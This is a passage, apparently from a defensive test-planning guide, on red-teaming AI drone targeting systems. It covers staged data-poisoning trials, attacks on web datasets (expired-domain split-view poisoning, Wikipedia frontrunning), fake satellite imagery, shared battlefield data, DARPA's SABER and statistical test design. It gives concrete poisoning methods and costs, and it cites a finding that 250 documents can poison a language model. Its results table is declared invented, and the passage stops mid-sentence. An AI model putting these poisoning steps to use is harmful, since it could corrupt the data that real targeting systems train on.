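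The claim is plausible but unconfirmed. Litnarovych and The Ukrainian Week both attribute it to Clash Report, an online outlet, so their articles count as one source. Clash Report credits Ukrainian military intelligence with scanning the aircraft, but the Security Service of Ukraine, a separate agency, carried out the attack. Litnarovych also writes that the museum aircraft helped to simulate radar profiles. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, the drones flew with ordinary webcams, so radar profiles would not have helped them.

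CSIS says that Ukrainian teams studied preserved aircraft to find weak points, and that the results "likely served as training data" for software on the drones. It also says that operators flew the drones remotely over Russian mobile networks, and that nobody has publicly confirmed any autonomous strikes. Ukrainska Pravda's *A dying breed* (2025) reports that the operators themselves trained to hit fuel tanks, missiles and avionics, so accurate hits on those points don't show that software chose them.

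Even if the reports are true, a museum bomber shows only the basic shape. It lacks the tyres that Russia laid on the wings of its own bombers. Ukraine could put tyres on a museum bomber and photograph it again, but only after seeing them in the field. Other sources, such as captured vehicles, parades, export customers and computer-generated pictures, have the same limit. They help most with equipment that the enemy sells, shares or has used for decades, and least with a cover or paint scheme that it has kept in storage.

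The museum story is also about an army gathering its own data, not corrupting anyone else's. None of the works cited here reports a deliberate attempt to poison an opponent's training data on a battlefield. Images of Russia's mannequins and striped trucks may well have entered Ukrainian training sets, but there is no evidence that Russia intended this. As with induced errors, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none occurred, because the false labels would be in the opponent's files.

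### A staged trial for the strike drone

For the strike drone, the red team should control only the scenes the drones photograph. For a month, it could park trucks in a new paint scheme along the test roads, with painted decoys among them and a white panel on the cruder decoys. The drones should operate as usual, and the analysts and developers should do their normal work without being told what is real. The testers should record how many days pass before anyone reports the new paint, how many pictures of the staged scenes the developers keep, and how many of those pictures the analysts label wrongly.

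The developers should then train one model on all the pictures and another on a copy of the set with the staged scenes replaced by an equal number of correctly labelled new-paint pictures. Without the replacements, the second model would do worse on the new paint for lack of examples. Training involves some randomness, so they should train each version several times. The testers can compare the two versions on real trucks in the new paint, on decoys, and on trucks carrying the white panel.

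If the developers' data selection keeps the staged pictures out of the training data, the testers should report that it stopped the attack, then add the pictures by hand and train again. They should report this second result separately, because it estimates the damage if the selection fails.

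## Poisoning through crowdsourced, open-source and commercial imagery

An enemy that stages scenes has to wait for its opponent's drones to photograph them, but it may be able to put its own material directly into the crowdsourced, open-source and commercial imagery that developers also train on. For each source, the planner should find out who can add or change pictures and, separately, who can add or change labels, because someone who can replace a picture often can't change its label.

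### Reports and photographs from the public

Ukrainians report Russian troops and equipment through e-Voroh ("e-Enemy"), a government chatbot. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister whose ministry ran the service, said that people in occupied territory had sent more than 660,000 reports in three years of full-scale war, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainians actively helping Army via enemy spotting chatbot*. Users can log in through Diia, the state's app for official services, and Fedorov said this login shows that the reports come from real Ukrainians and not Russian hoaxers. He added that Russia was trying to hamper the service. He was praising his own ministry's work and gave no count of false reports.

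A login identifies who sent a report but doesn't confirm that the truck in the photograph is real. An honest villager could mistake an inflatable launcher for a real one, and occupying troops could force a resident to send a false report. In either case, the report would mislead analysts only if they still believed it after comparing it with other intelligence, and it would affect a detector only if developers kept the photograph for training.

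Cloned chatbots are the better-documented form of interference. Chuguiv Gromada's *The enemy is cloning government chatbots*, a notice from a Ukrainian municipality, warns of six copies of e-Voroh and says that some cloned bots can pass data to the enemy. Detector Media's *Eight fake chats copying the official “Main Intelligence Bot”* describes copies of the military intelligence service's bot, aimed especially at people under occupation. These clones steal genuine reports, which endangers the senders and may leave gaps in the data, but they don't add false pictures to the real service.

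On social media, anyone can post a picture and write its caption, and usually nobody checks either beforehand. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that the New York Times counted more than 110 AI-generated pictures and videos in the first two weeks of the 2026 war in Iran.

Buying pictures from an agency doesn't remove the risk. According to The Decoder, *Der Spiegel* withdrew several pictures of Iran that were very likely AI-generated. They came from the agency SalamPix and reached German image databases through the French agency Abaca Press. An Iranian photographer admitted to feeding pictures from a Revolutionary Guards platform into the supply chain without labelling them. A developer who bought one of those pictures would have received material supplied by the enemy, even though the invoice came from an agency.

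However, most people photograph trucks from the ground. A detector that searches from 300 metres up learns less from those pictures than from drone video, so the fakes among them should also affect it less.

### Two attacks on web datasets

Many large public image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, because storing and republishing the pictures would be expensive and raise privacy and copyright problems. Developers download the pictures, sometimes years after someone compiled the list. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an outsider could exploit this, and a related attack on datasets built from Wikipedia.

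They call the attack on lists split-view poisoning, because the compiler and the later user see different content at the same address. It relies on the fact that people only rent web domains:

1. The owner of a website stops paying, and the domain expires.
2. The attacker buys it and now controls what every address on it returns.
3. The dataset still pairs those addresses with the original captions, so the attacker looks for domains whose captions suit its purpose.
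4. Anyone who downloads the dataset from then on receives the attacker's pictures under the old captions.

For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01 per cent, or about 40,000, of the roughly 400 million pictures listed in LAION-400M. Older lists generally have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. Because COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, 0.1 per cent of its pictures were already on expired domains the day it came out. Those domains cost less than $1,000 in total.

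To find out whether anyone still downloaded images from the lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months, but they sent back an error message instead of a picture.

They also measured the effect on a model by replacing 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of the total, and leaving the captions alone. The trained model gave one chosen picture the wrong label they wanted in 60 per cent of attempts. That is a high rate for so few pictures, but a truck's owner needs the model to fail on pictures that nobody has taken yet, from many heights and angles. A military developer would also train the model further on overhead pictures, which might weaken the effect.

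The other attack, frontrunning, depends on timing. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its English edition twice a month, and many developers train language models on these copies. The copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given page. An attacker could insert false text just before then, and the published copy would keep it even if volunteers removed it from the live page an hour later. From the usual speed of corrections, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English articles. In other languages, the median was 8.2 per cent. They made no edits, and they consider such rates unlikely in practice because Wikipedia limits and bans suspicious editors.

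### What has changed since 2023

Developers can stop split-view poisoning with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for each picture, and the download program discards any picture whose hash doesn't match. Six of the datasets now come with hashes, and the researchers added the check as an option to the most popular download program.

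Checking pictures against their original hashes can discard many harmless ones, because websites often resize or re-encode pictures. One older dataset, CC3M, lists 3.3 million pictures, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those matched the original files. A strict check would therefore discard 62 per cent of the surviving pictures, and a developer short of data may turn it off. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

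As defences against frontrunning, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying pages in random order or delaying the release of each copy so that moderators can correct it. Volunteers undo about 50 per cent of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so a day's delay would catch most of them. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability to frontrunning.

Governments have since acted on the warning. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives advice on protecting training data. According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, the guidance covers both attacks and repeats the $60 figure.

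Later work on language models suggests that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents were enough to poison a model regardless of its size, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*. The finding concerns text, so it is weak evidence of how many pictures would poison a truck detector, but it is a reason not to assume that a very large dataset makes a few poisoned pictures harmless.

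Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the split-view attack. They found one domain that fitted the pattern, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. The search is several years old, and neither dataset was military.

### Volunteer maps and ready-made models

Developers can label satellite images cheaply by overlaying a map and using its buildings and roads as labels. Anyone with an account can edit OpenStreetMap, the best-known volunteer map, though other volunteers may later correct the edits. An enemy who moves or deletes an outline therefore changes the label. The enemy needs only an account and a change small enough to go uncorrected until someone downloads the map. This resembles the Wikipedia attack described by Carlini and colleagues, but they didn't measure how quickly mappers correct errors.

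A false map edit could mislabel a depot or remove a road that a drone's software uses to decide where to search. It can't train a detector to overlook a truck, because maps show things that stay in one place.

If developers use a ready-made model, the enemy doesn't have to influence the training data, because the publisher has already trained the model. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and were still finding them a year later. These files contained ordinary malware that could run when someone opened them, which threatened the developer's computer. They are not evidence that anyone had altered how a model recognises objects. To do that, an enemy would have to publish a model good enough to attract military developers, or take over a popular one, before the developers chose which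 model to use.

Smith and Ingram recommend checksums, digital signatures and testing in isolation. A checksum shows that the developer received the file the publisher posted, which doesn't help if the publisher is the enemy. Smith and Ingram also cite attacks on object detectors that take effect only when engineers compress the model. A small drone usually needs a compressed model, so testers should run the version deployed on the drone, not the full-size original.

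### Fabricated satellite pictures

An outsider would have to break into a commercial satellite company's archive to change a picture there. Altering a copy and posting it as genuine is much easier. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026), an AFP report, describes several fakes from spring 2026. Java News' *Lufta Digjitale, si Inteligjenca Artificiale po manipulon imazhet satelitore*, which relays a check by Deutsche Welle, describes another from an account posing as the Chinese imagery company MizarVision.

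| What the picture claimed to show | Who spread it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A US radar in Qatar, destroyed | Tehran Times, a state-aligned newspaper | The cars stood exactly where they did in a 2025 Google Earth picture of a base in Bahrain |
| A painted aircraft in Iran that US and Israeli jets had mistaken for a real one | Social-media accounts | Meaningless coordinates, and an invisible watermark from Google's AI tools |
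| Smoke over Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery | The false MizarVision account | Nearly identical plumes, and a denial from the real company |
| A terminal on fire at Niamey airport, Niger | Social-media accounts | Satellite pictures from the company Vantor |

An event may have happened even if a picture of it is fake. Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war* reports that genuine pictures from the satellite company Planet Labs did show damage to the American radar system. An analyst who learned that the Tehran Times picture was fake and concluded that the radar was intact would also have been wrong.

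Fakes are also becoming easier to make. In July 2026 Google introduced an AI feature for satellite images, then paused it after journalists, human rights advocates and open-source analysts objected (Brumfiel, 2026, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*).

All of these pictures were made to deceive people, and none of the reports suggests that one entered a military training set. A single picture can mislead an analyst if it arrives at the right hour, but to poison a model the enemy usually needs many pictures that share a consistent wrong label and resemble the images the model will process in use. The enemy also needs them in the data before training begins. Training a truck detector on pictures of a burning refinery would not help the enemy, but training a bomb damage assessment model on them might.

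A fake image loses most of its influence on analysts once someone exposes it. But a developer's program may already have saved it, and the model will still train on it unless someone deletes it. A deceived analyst can also introduce a fake into the training data, for example by marking a launcher in a false picture and sending the label to the developers.

Some military writers want their own side to use poisoning. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published by West Point's Lieber Institute, argues that the United States could covertly corrupt an opponent's training data so that its drones misidentify American vehicles. It predicts that China and Russia will defend themselves by validating datasets and looking for anomalies. It doesn't show that anyone has carried out such an operation.

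### Ukraine's data and its allies

Ukraine can now offer its combat footage to other countries. In January 2026 it opened the Dataroom, where Ukrainian companies can train and check their models in an environment built with the American company Palantir (Gosselin-Malo, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, 2026). More than 100 companies had access by 11 June, but public releases don't set out the data rights (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software*, 2026).

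Reuters reported in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* that in March Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced a platform for allies with "millions of annotated images". Britain became the first foreign partner to get access to another platform, Avengers AI Labs, under an agreement signed in Kyiv on 24 August. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, writes that its pictures come from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors and show tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. A month later Ukraine opened five million frames to up to 12 British firms, which must train their models inside the platform because the data can't leave it (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*).

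The locked platform protects the frames from theft. It also limits who can change them, because a company can be allowed to train on frames without being allowed to edit them. An ally should still ask who can add frames and correct labels, since an enemy would have reason to steal an account with those rights.

Russia can influence what the cameras record without an account on the platform. If a Russian decoy fooled a Ukrainian analyst in 2025, a British firm and every other company on the platform may train on the false label in 2026. Antoniuk reports that, according to Ukraine's Defence Ministry, systems trained on the data help to identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. The ministry is promoting its own system, and the figure doesn't measure accuracy, but if it is roughly right, many targeting decisions depend on the same labels.

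Sharing also helps defenders, because when more companies work on the same frames, someone is more likely to notice a bad label. This works only if they can report the error and the platform's staff correct it for everyone. A firm that can't take the data off the platform has no copy to examine later, so it should ask for a list of the frames used to train each version of its model.

### What each defence misses

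Provenance records show where each picture came from and who has changed it since. NSA recommends a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite, along with hashes and a digital signature when a dataset arrives. *AI Integrity* (2026) combines auditable records with filters that look for poisoned content. The records would expose someone who altered a file after it arrived, but not a picture that was already false, such as a drone's photograph of a decoy, which has a perfect record. NSA similarly warns that content credentials, which are signed information attached to a media file, can't by themselves show whether the content is true.

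Records of where each picture came from are most useful after developers discover poisoning. If they learn that one agency sold them pictures supplied by the enemy, they can find every picture from that agency, delete them and retrain the model. Without records, they would have to inspect every picture or discard far more of them.

NSA also suggests that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data. This certificate gives limited assurance because it does not cover poisoning that nobody has discovered.

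Cross-checking against another sensor worked at Niamey because an airport terminal stays where it is. A truck may not. Suppose that a photograph shows a truck that parked for three hours, and that a satellite passes once a day at a time unrelated to the truck's movements:

chance that the satellite could have seen it = 3 ÷ 24 = 12.5 per cent

Cloud would lower this further, so a truck missing from the satellite picture is very weak evidence that the photograph is false. The second sensor can also become unavailable. During the war in Iran, according to The Decoder, Planet Labs lengthened its delay on high-resolution pictures of the region from four days to two weeks, and Vantor blocked pictures of US and allied bases. Both companies said they weren't acting on government orders. Such restrictions would affect an army with its own satellites less than they affect journalists. Even a prompt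 second picture may show the same inflatable decoy.

Duplicate detection finds pictures that are copies or near-copies. It should work on fakes like the Tehran Times picture, which began as a real Google Earth image, if the original is in the collection. It also stops 500 reposts of one fake from counting as 500 examples. It would miss 500 different generated pictures, or one decoy that 20 honest people photographed from different angles. Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker can fool perceptual hashes, the codes that programs often use to find similar pictures. If the program always keeps the newest or sharpest copy, it may also keep the altered picture and delete the original.

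Trusted test pictures, which the developers never see, reveal poisoning from any source if it makes the model noticeably worse on them. They miss backdoors, and they can miss damage to a single type of vehicle. Suppose the trusted set has 400 trucks, including 20 of a new type, and poisoning cuts recall on that type from 80 to 60 per cent. The detector then finds 316 trucks instead of 320, and overall recall falls from 80 to 79 per cent, a drop that could easily be put down to chance. Testers should report results for each type separately and include more of the types the enemy most wants to hide.

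### Sources for the strike drone

Suppose the developers of the strike drone use eight sources. The table covers the enemy described in the access statement, which hasn't broken into any network. The table's entries are judgements.

| Source and use | Who can add or alter material | Who checks it | What this enemy would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drones' own video, for most truck pictures | The developers | Their analysts | Convincing decoys in view of the drones |
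| Citizen reports, for tips and a few photographs | Residents with a verified account | Intelligence analysts | A decoy that a resident sees, or control over a resident |
| Social media, for early pictures of new paint | Anyone | Only the developers | An account and good fakes |
| A public list of web pictures, for extra training | Whoever owns the web addresses | A hash check, if there is one and the developers use it | A small budget, and expired domains with useful captions |
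| A volunteer map, to mark roads | Anyone with an account | Other volunteers, later | An edit that lasts until the next download |
| Commercial satellite pictures, for roads and depots | The company | The company | A reseller or analyst who accepts an altered copy |
| A public base model, as the starting point | Its publisher | Its users, unevenly | A popular model of its own, before the developers choose |
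| An ally's battlefield data, for more trucks | The ally's staff | The ally's analysts | Decoys that deceive the ally |

Social media is the easiest of these sources for an enemy to plant pictures in, and it has the most influence on the training data just after the enemy changes its paint scheme. In the first week, the drones might collect 600 usable pictures of the new scheme while developers find 400 online. If the enemy posted 100 of the online pictures, its fakes make up 100 of the 1,000 pictures, or 10 per cent. After four weeks of flying, the drones have 2,400 pictures and the fakes' share falls to 100 of 2,800, or 3.6 per cent. The developers could use the online pictures for a quick first update and drop them once their own drones have taken enough.

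The testers can measure several of these risks without posting anything in public. The red team should make private copies of the social-media feed and the map, add marked fakes to them, and let the developers collect from the copies as usual. The testers should count how many fakes reach the training set and record which check stopped the others. They should leave the web list out of the first trials if the developers have kept a hashed copy of the pictures from before the war, since later changes to the websites can't affect that copy.

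They should then tell the developers that a particular source is compromised, and time how long the developers take to find and remove every picture from it and produce a clean model. If the source is the public base model, deleting pictures won't be enough, and the developers will have to start again from another model, so they should find out before a war whether they have one.

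## Turning the access statement into a test and reading the results

A hidden-box enemy could use nets, stripes, computed patterns, decoys, false navigation signals and staged scenes against the strike drone, and the testers can't fly every combination. Before testing starts, they have to decide who plays the enemy, what resources that team gets, and how many flights each comparison needs.

### Settings for the red team

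Tests usually need to cover only two access levels, the one the enemy probably has and the one it would gain from the most likely loss. For the strike drone, these are hidden-box and white-box access. A black-box team is worth adding if the engineers think the enemy could run a captured drone but not extract its model. Each extra level needs its own test flights.

| Setting | Hidden-box team | White-box team |
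|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Camera details from wrecks, public base models, its own pictures of the trucks | The same, plus a copy of the current model |
| Physical means | Paint, fabric, nets, heat screens, decoys, smoke | The same |
| Preparation | Four months | Four months |
| Money | $1,500 per truck | $1,500 per truck |
| Feedback | Whether a practice drone attacks, over 120 flights | The same, plus unlimited runs of the model |

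Both teams get the same physical means and budget, so they differ only in their access to the model. The budget applies to each truck because the enemy has to protect a fleet. A hand-fitted cover costing $40,000 would show what is possible for one truck, but an enemy with 3,000 trucks would have to spend $120 million on such covers. The 120 practice flights match the four weeks of overflights that this enemy could observe between monthly updates. Cybersecurity testers handle the intruder separately, as the access statement requires.

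Limiting attempts also reduces the chance that a useless pattern will appear to work by luck. Suppose the drone normally misses 40 per cent of trucks, and the red team tries ten useless patterns on ten practice passes each. The chance that at least one pattern appears to cause seven or more misses is about 43 per cent. The red team should therefore use the practice passes to choose its best design, and the testers should measure that design only on new flights.

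The flights need an untreated truck, a conventionally concealed truck, and a size-matched control for each computed pattern. Before the flights, the red team should also show that its printed pattern fools its own surrogate model from close range. If the pattern doesn't, the team may have printed it badly and would learn little about the drone from a failure in the air.

A test also needs at least one round of retraining, because a trick that works for three weeks looks the same on the first day as one that works for a year. It could run as follows:

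1. The drones fly over the treated trucks. The developers receive the video and the analysts' labels, as they would in war, but no list of the treatments.
2. The developers retrain the model on their normal schedule, which is monthly for this drone.
3. The drones fly over the same treatments in new places.
4. If there is time, the red team gets a month to change its designs, and the drones fly once more.

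The testers should record separately how long it takes someone to notice the new camouflage and how long the retraining takes. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that the off-road vehicles from RACER, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, can adapt a model to new terrain in about a day, where earlier vehicles often needed weeks. But a drone's developers must first discover that the enemy has repainted its trucks, whereas a crew that moves a vehicle already knows that the terrain is new.

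### SABER, the fullest public example

DARPA's SABER programme combines most of these elements. Its manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that work on attacks against AI had been "overly focused on the model". His red team can also attack the rest of the system, combining physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic methods. Companies build the tools, a government team uses them, and other research teams supply the vehicles.

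Bastian's solicitation describes two nine-month exercises. In the first, a ground vehicle drives itself across country to a goal while the red team tries to slow it down. In the second, drones fly missions such as reconnaissance and strikes while the red team tries to make the missions fail. Each exercise has four week-long events, in months one, three, six and nine. At the first event the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline for the others. The exercises include a working pipeline for retraining models, and DARPA told bidders that it would test poisoned data pipelines.

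DARPA will also judge the red team by how far it degrades the decisions of a human "on the loop", meaning someone who supervises the system and can step in. A SABER result about supervision wouldn't transfer directly to the strike drone, whose operator has to approve each attack.

The red team's access varies between SABER runs. Under the solicitation, it starts with no passwords, no planted backdoors and no copy of the model. DARPA has also told bidders that there will be experiments at all four access levels, with different amounts of information about the system. Both can be true if DARPA releases information for only some runs, so readers of a SABER result will need to know what the red team had in that run.

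Average speed and mission success are better measures than a detector's score, because a commander cares about them directly. The programme's overall metric is harder to interpret. It scores the red team as:

ARTE = 1 ÷ (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled from 0 to 1, and the θ values are weights that add up to 1. DARPA wants the score to rise 40 per cent above the baseline by the last event of each exercise.

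Suppose the weights are equal, T and C are both 0.6, and the baseline attack leaves the vehicle with 90 per cent of its speed (P = 0.9). The score is 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. Halving the time and cost raises it to 2.0, which meets the 40 per cent target even though the vehicle is no slower than under the baseline attack. Cutting P to 0.3 with T and C unchanged also gives 2.0, but the vehicle then loses 70 per cent of its speed. The score is reasonable for comparing red-team tools, since a cheap attack is more likely to occur, but someone deciding whether to use the vehicle needs P on its own.

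For the drones, Bastian's slides pair mission failure under attack with mission success without it. Dividing the first by the second would make P rise as the attack improved, and the red team's score would fall. A planner who copies the metric should use the solicitation's version, which has the same measure in the numerator and denominator.

A week-long event also limits what SABER can measure. A team that manages ten drone missions a day gets 70 in a week, or about 17 at each of the four access levels. Even if every mission at one level succeeded, the true failure rate could still be 16 per cent. The ground exercise should give more information per run, because it measures speed rather than only success or failure.

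The programme is running late. DARPA planned to start in November 2025, but BAE Systems won its $3.9 million contract in early February 2026 and Lockheed Martin won $4.7 million later that month (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million award in May for physical attacks and field tests. If February was month one, the ground exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, and the drone exercise starts in March 2027.

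These announcements contain no test results. Participants in the events need a Secret clearance, and DARPA has to approve any publication, so outsiders may never see the detailed figures. For now, SABER is useful as a design to copy but not as evidence of how well any attack works.

### Official guidance and a smaller testing office

The Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI systems requires live-fire tests to include poisoning and evasion attacks, but lets the tester decide how much access the attacker has. The manual may soon change, because the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) says in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it will re-examine and overhaul its policy, guidance and manuals. A planner should check which edition applies and name it in the test plan.

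The office has far fewer people to check such plans. In the memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop every function that the law doesn't require. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) puts the remaining staff at 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The cuts also stopped the office's work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, the think tank that supported it, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

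*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits for Congress, found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO also asked whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee fast-track and classified programmes. The report didn't single out AI, but an army in a hurry may well buy an AI-enabled drone through one of these programmes. It might then happen that nobody outside the programme asks what access the red team had, which is a good reason to put the access statement on the first page of the test report.

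The testing office wants to save flights by combining data from contractors, developmental tests and operational tests. This makes sense only if each record includes the attacker's access. Suppose a contractor runs 900 white-box attacks on image files, and the detector finds the truck in 90 of them. In 100 hidden-box field passes, it finds the truck 60 times. The combined rate is 150 ÷ 1,000, or 15 per cent, which matches neither the 10 per cent rate on the image files nor the 60 per cent rate in the field.

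The office also continues to recommend design of experiments, which means varying several factors together according to a plan. For the strike drone, the testers could fly 96 flights, with 16 around noon and 16 at dusk at each of three sites. Every flight passes eight trucks, one for each treatment, in a random order. The testers can use all 96 flights to compare treatments, and can also compare the 48 noon flights with the 48 dusk flights. The weather on each flight is the same for every treatment, so a hazy day can't favour one of them. The testers should move the trucks and change operators between flights, or the operators will start to remember where the trucks are.

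### What a zero means

Testers often find that an attack never succeeded, or that operators never approved a bad strike. The bound applied earlier to the patch photographs gives the highest plausible rate, p, after n independent trials without a success. It can be rewritten as:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Trials without a success | 3 ÷ n | Exact bound |
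|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Sixty trials with no successes are therefore needed to keep the bound at 5 per cent. One success among the 60 raises it to nearly 8 per cent, and the testers would then need 93 trials in total, with no further successes, to bring it back to 5. They should fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the bound invalid.

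The formula assumes independent trials, and video frames are not independent. Zhang and colleagues, in the RAND report, argue that even a patch that works 99 per cent of the time wouldn't hide a target for long. A camera recording 30 frames a second would still detect the target every 3.3 seconds on average:

1 ÷ (30 × 0.01) ≈ 3.3 seconds

This treats each frame as an independent trial. But the truck, the light and the angle hardly change in a thirtieth of a second, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If each one-second stretch succeeds or fails as a whole, the average gap is 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100 seconds.

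The difference is large for the strike drone. From 300 metres, its daylight camera covers about 270 metres of road in the direction of flight, so at 20 metres per second a parked truck stays in view for 13.5 seconds, or 405 frames.

| What succeeds or fails together | Independent chances per pass | Chance of at least one detection per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Single frames | 405 | 98% |
| One-second stretches | 13.5 | 13% |
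| The whole pass | 1 | 1% |

With the same 99 per cent patch, the drone finds either nearly every truck or hardly any, depending on an assumption that figure leaves out. The real detection rate is probably somewhere in between, and testers can find it by measuring how long detections last in their own video.

Assuming independent frames can also understate the chance of detection. To avoid false alarms, some systems report a truck only after several detections in a row. If the strike drone required three, independent frames would produce a report in only about 0.04 per cent of passes. With one-second stretches, the figure would stay at 13 per cent, because a stretch in which the evasion fails gives 30 detections in a row.

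Counting frames as trials also makes a small test look large. Ten passes of 405 frames give 4,050 frames, and if the detector finds nothing in any of them, 3 ÷ n suggests a detection rate below 0.07 per cent. Counting passes, the bound on the chance of a detection in a pass is 26 per cent. The standard correction for grouped data is:

effective number of trials = frames ÷ (1 + (frames per pass − 1) × ρ)

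ρ measures how similar the frames within a pass are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Even at ρ = 0.1, the 4,050 frames are equivalent to only about 98 independent ones. The simplest rule is to report results by pass and use the frames to explain why a pass succeeded or failed.

### Results for the strike drone

The figures below are invented, but they follow the design described above. Each entry counts the passes in which the operator approved an attack on the truck. The second round took place after one monthly update and had half as many flights.

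| Truck | First round, of 96 | After retraining, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, plain | 58 (60%) | 29 (60%) |
| Moving, striped | 47 (49%) | 28 (58%) |
| Moving, random pattern | 45 (47%) | 26 (54%) |
| Moving, pattern computed on surrogates | 40 (42%) | 24 (50%) |
| Moving, pattern computed on the real model | 27 (28%) | 21 (44%) |
| Parked, plain | 56 (58%) | 28 (58%) |
| Parked, net and foliage | 19 (20%) | 12 (25%) |
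| Parked, net and heat screen | 8 (8%) | 4 (8%) |

The pattern computed on surrogates did 5 points better for the enemy than the random one. The usual 95 per cent range for a difference between two rates is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

The difference between these two patterns ranges from 9 points in favour of the random one to 19 points in favour of the computed one, so the test doesn't show whether the computation helped. The pattern computed on the real model beat the random one by 19 points, with a range from 5 to 32, so a stolen model probably helps this enemy.

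The testers also ran video of 2,000 civilian lorries through both versions of the model. The original flagged 10 of them, or 0.5 per cent, and the retrained model flagged 28, or 1.4 per cent. Operators then reviewed video of 60 different civilian lorries that the retrained model had flagged, and approved no attacks. In separate runs with 60 unheated and 60 heated decoys, operators approved attacks on 12 of the unheated ones and 31 of the heated ones.

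### How a true sentence misleads

An accurate sentence about these results can still give a commander the wrong idea. The table includes two sentences from imaginary weaker tests.

| Error | Sentence in a test report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A full-knowledge result quoted as field risk | "Adversarial camouflage cut attacks from 60 to 28 per cent." | The enemy would need a copy of the current model. Without one, the figure was 42 per cent, and a random pattern gave 47. |
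| A failed weak attack read as safety | "The drone withstood adversarial attack." | The red team had a week, and its pattern didn't fool its own surrogate either. |
| Missing civilians | "Retraining restored performance against striped trucks." | It also nearly tripled the share of civilian lorries flagged. |
| A single range or season | "Stripes had no effect in 96 flights." | All 96 took place on one desert range in July. |

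The full-knowledge error is common because most published attacks assume full knowledge. DARPA's *SABER* programme page describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as largely unknown, which is no reason to ignore them. A reader who dismisses the 28 per cent because no enemy has stolen the model yet will have no plan if one does.

A failed attack is harder to interpret because attacks can fail for many reasons. The report should give the team's preparation time, budget, number of designs and result in the positive check. If a capable team had four months, easily fooled its surrogate and still failed in the air, that is fair evidence that this kind of attack is difficult.

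Civilian harm is usually missing from test results because the test range has no civilians. A report without a civilian figure should state that the harm was not measured, since readers can easily mistake a blank for a zero.

More flights at one site can't replace more sites. Suppose a pattern works in one of every five kinds of terrain the drone will cross. A test at a single site has an 80 per cent chance of missing the weakness, however many flights it includes. With three sites the chance is 0.8³, or 51 per cent, and getting it below 5 per cent takes 14 sites. No one will pay for 14, so the testers should choose sites that differ as much as possible and use simulation to look for other terrain where the pattern might work. SABER has a similar limit. DARPA told bidders to plan for the ground exercise on the West Coast and the drone exercise on the East Coast, so nine months of events would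 test each vehicle in several seasons but possibly only one region.

### The finding

A finding for the strike drone should state the access first, keep military trucks and protected vehicles apart, and list what the test didn't cover:

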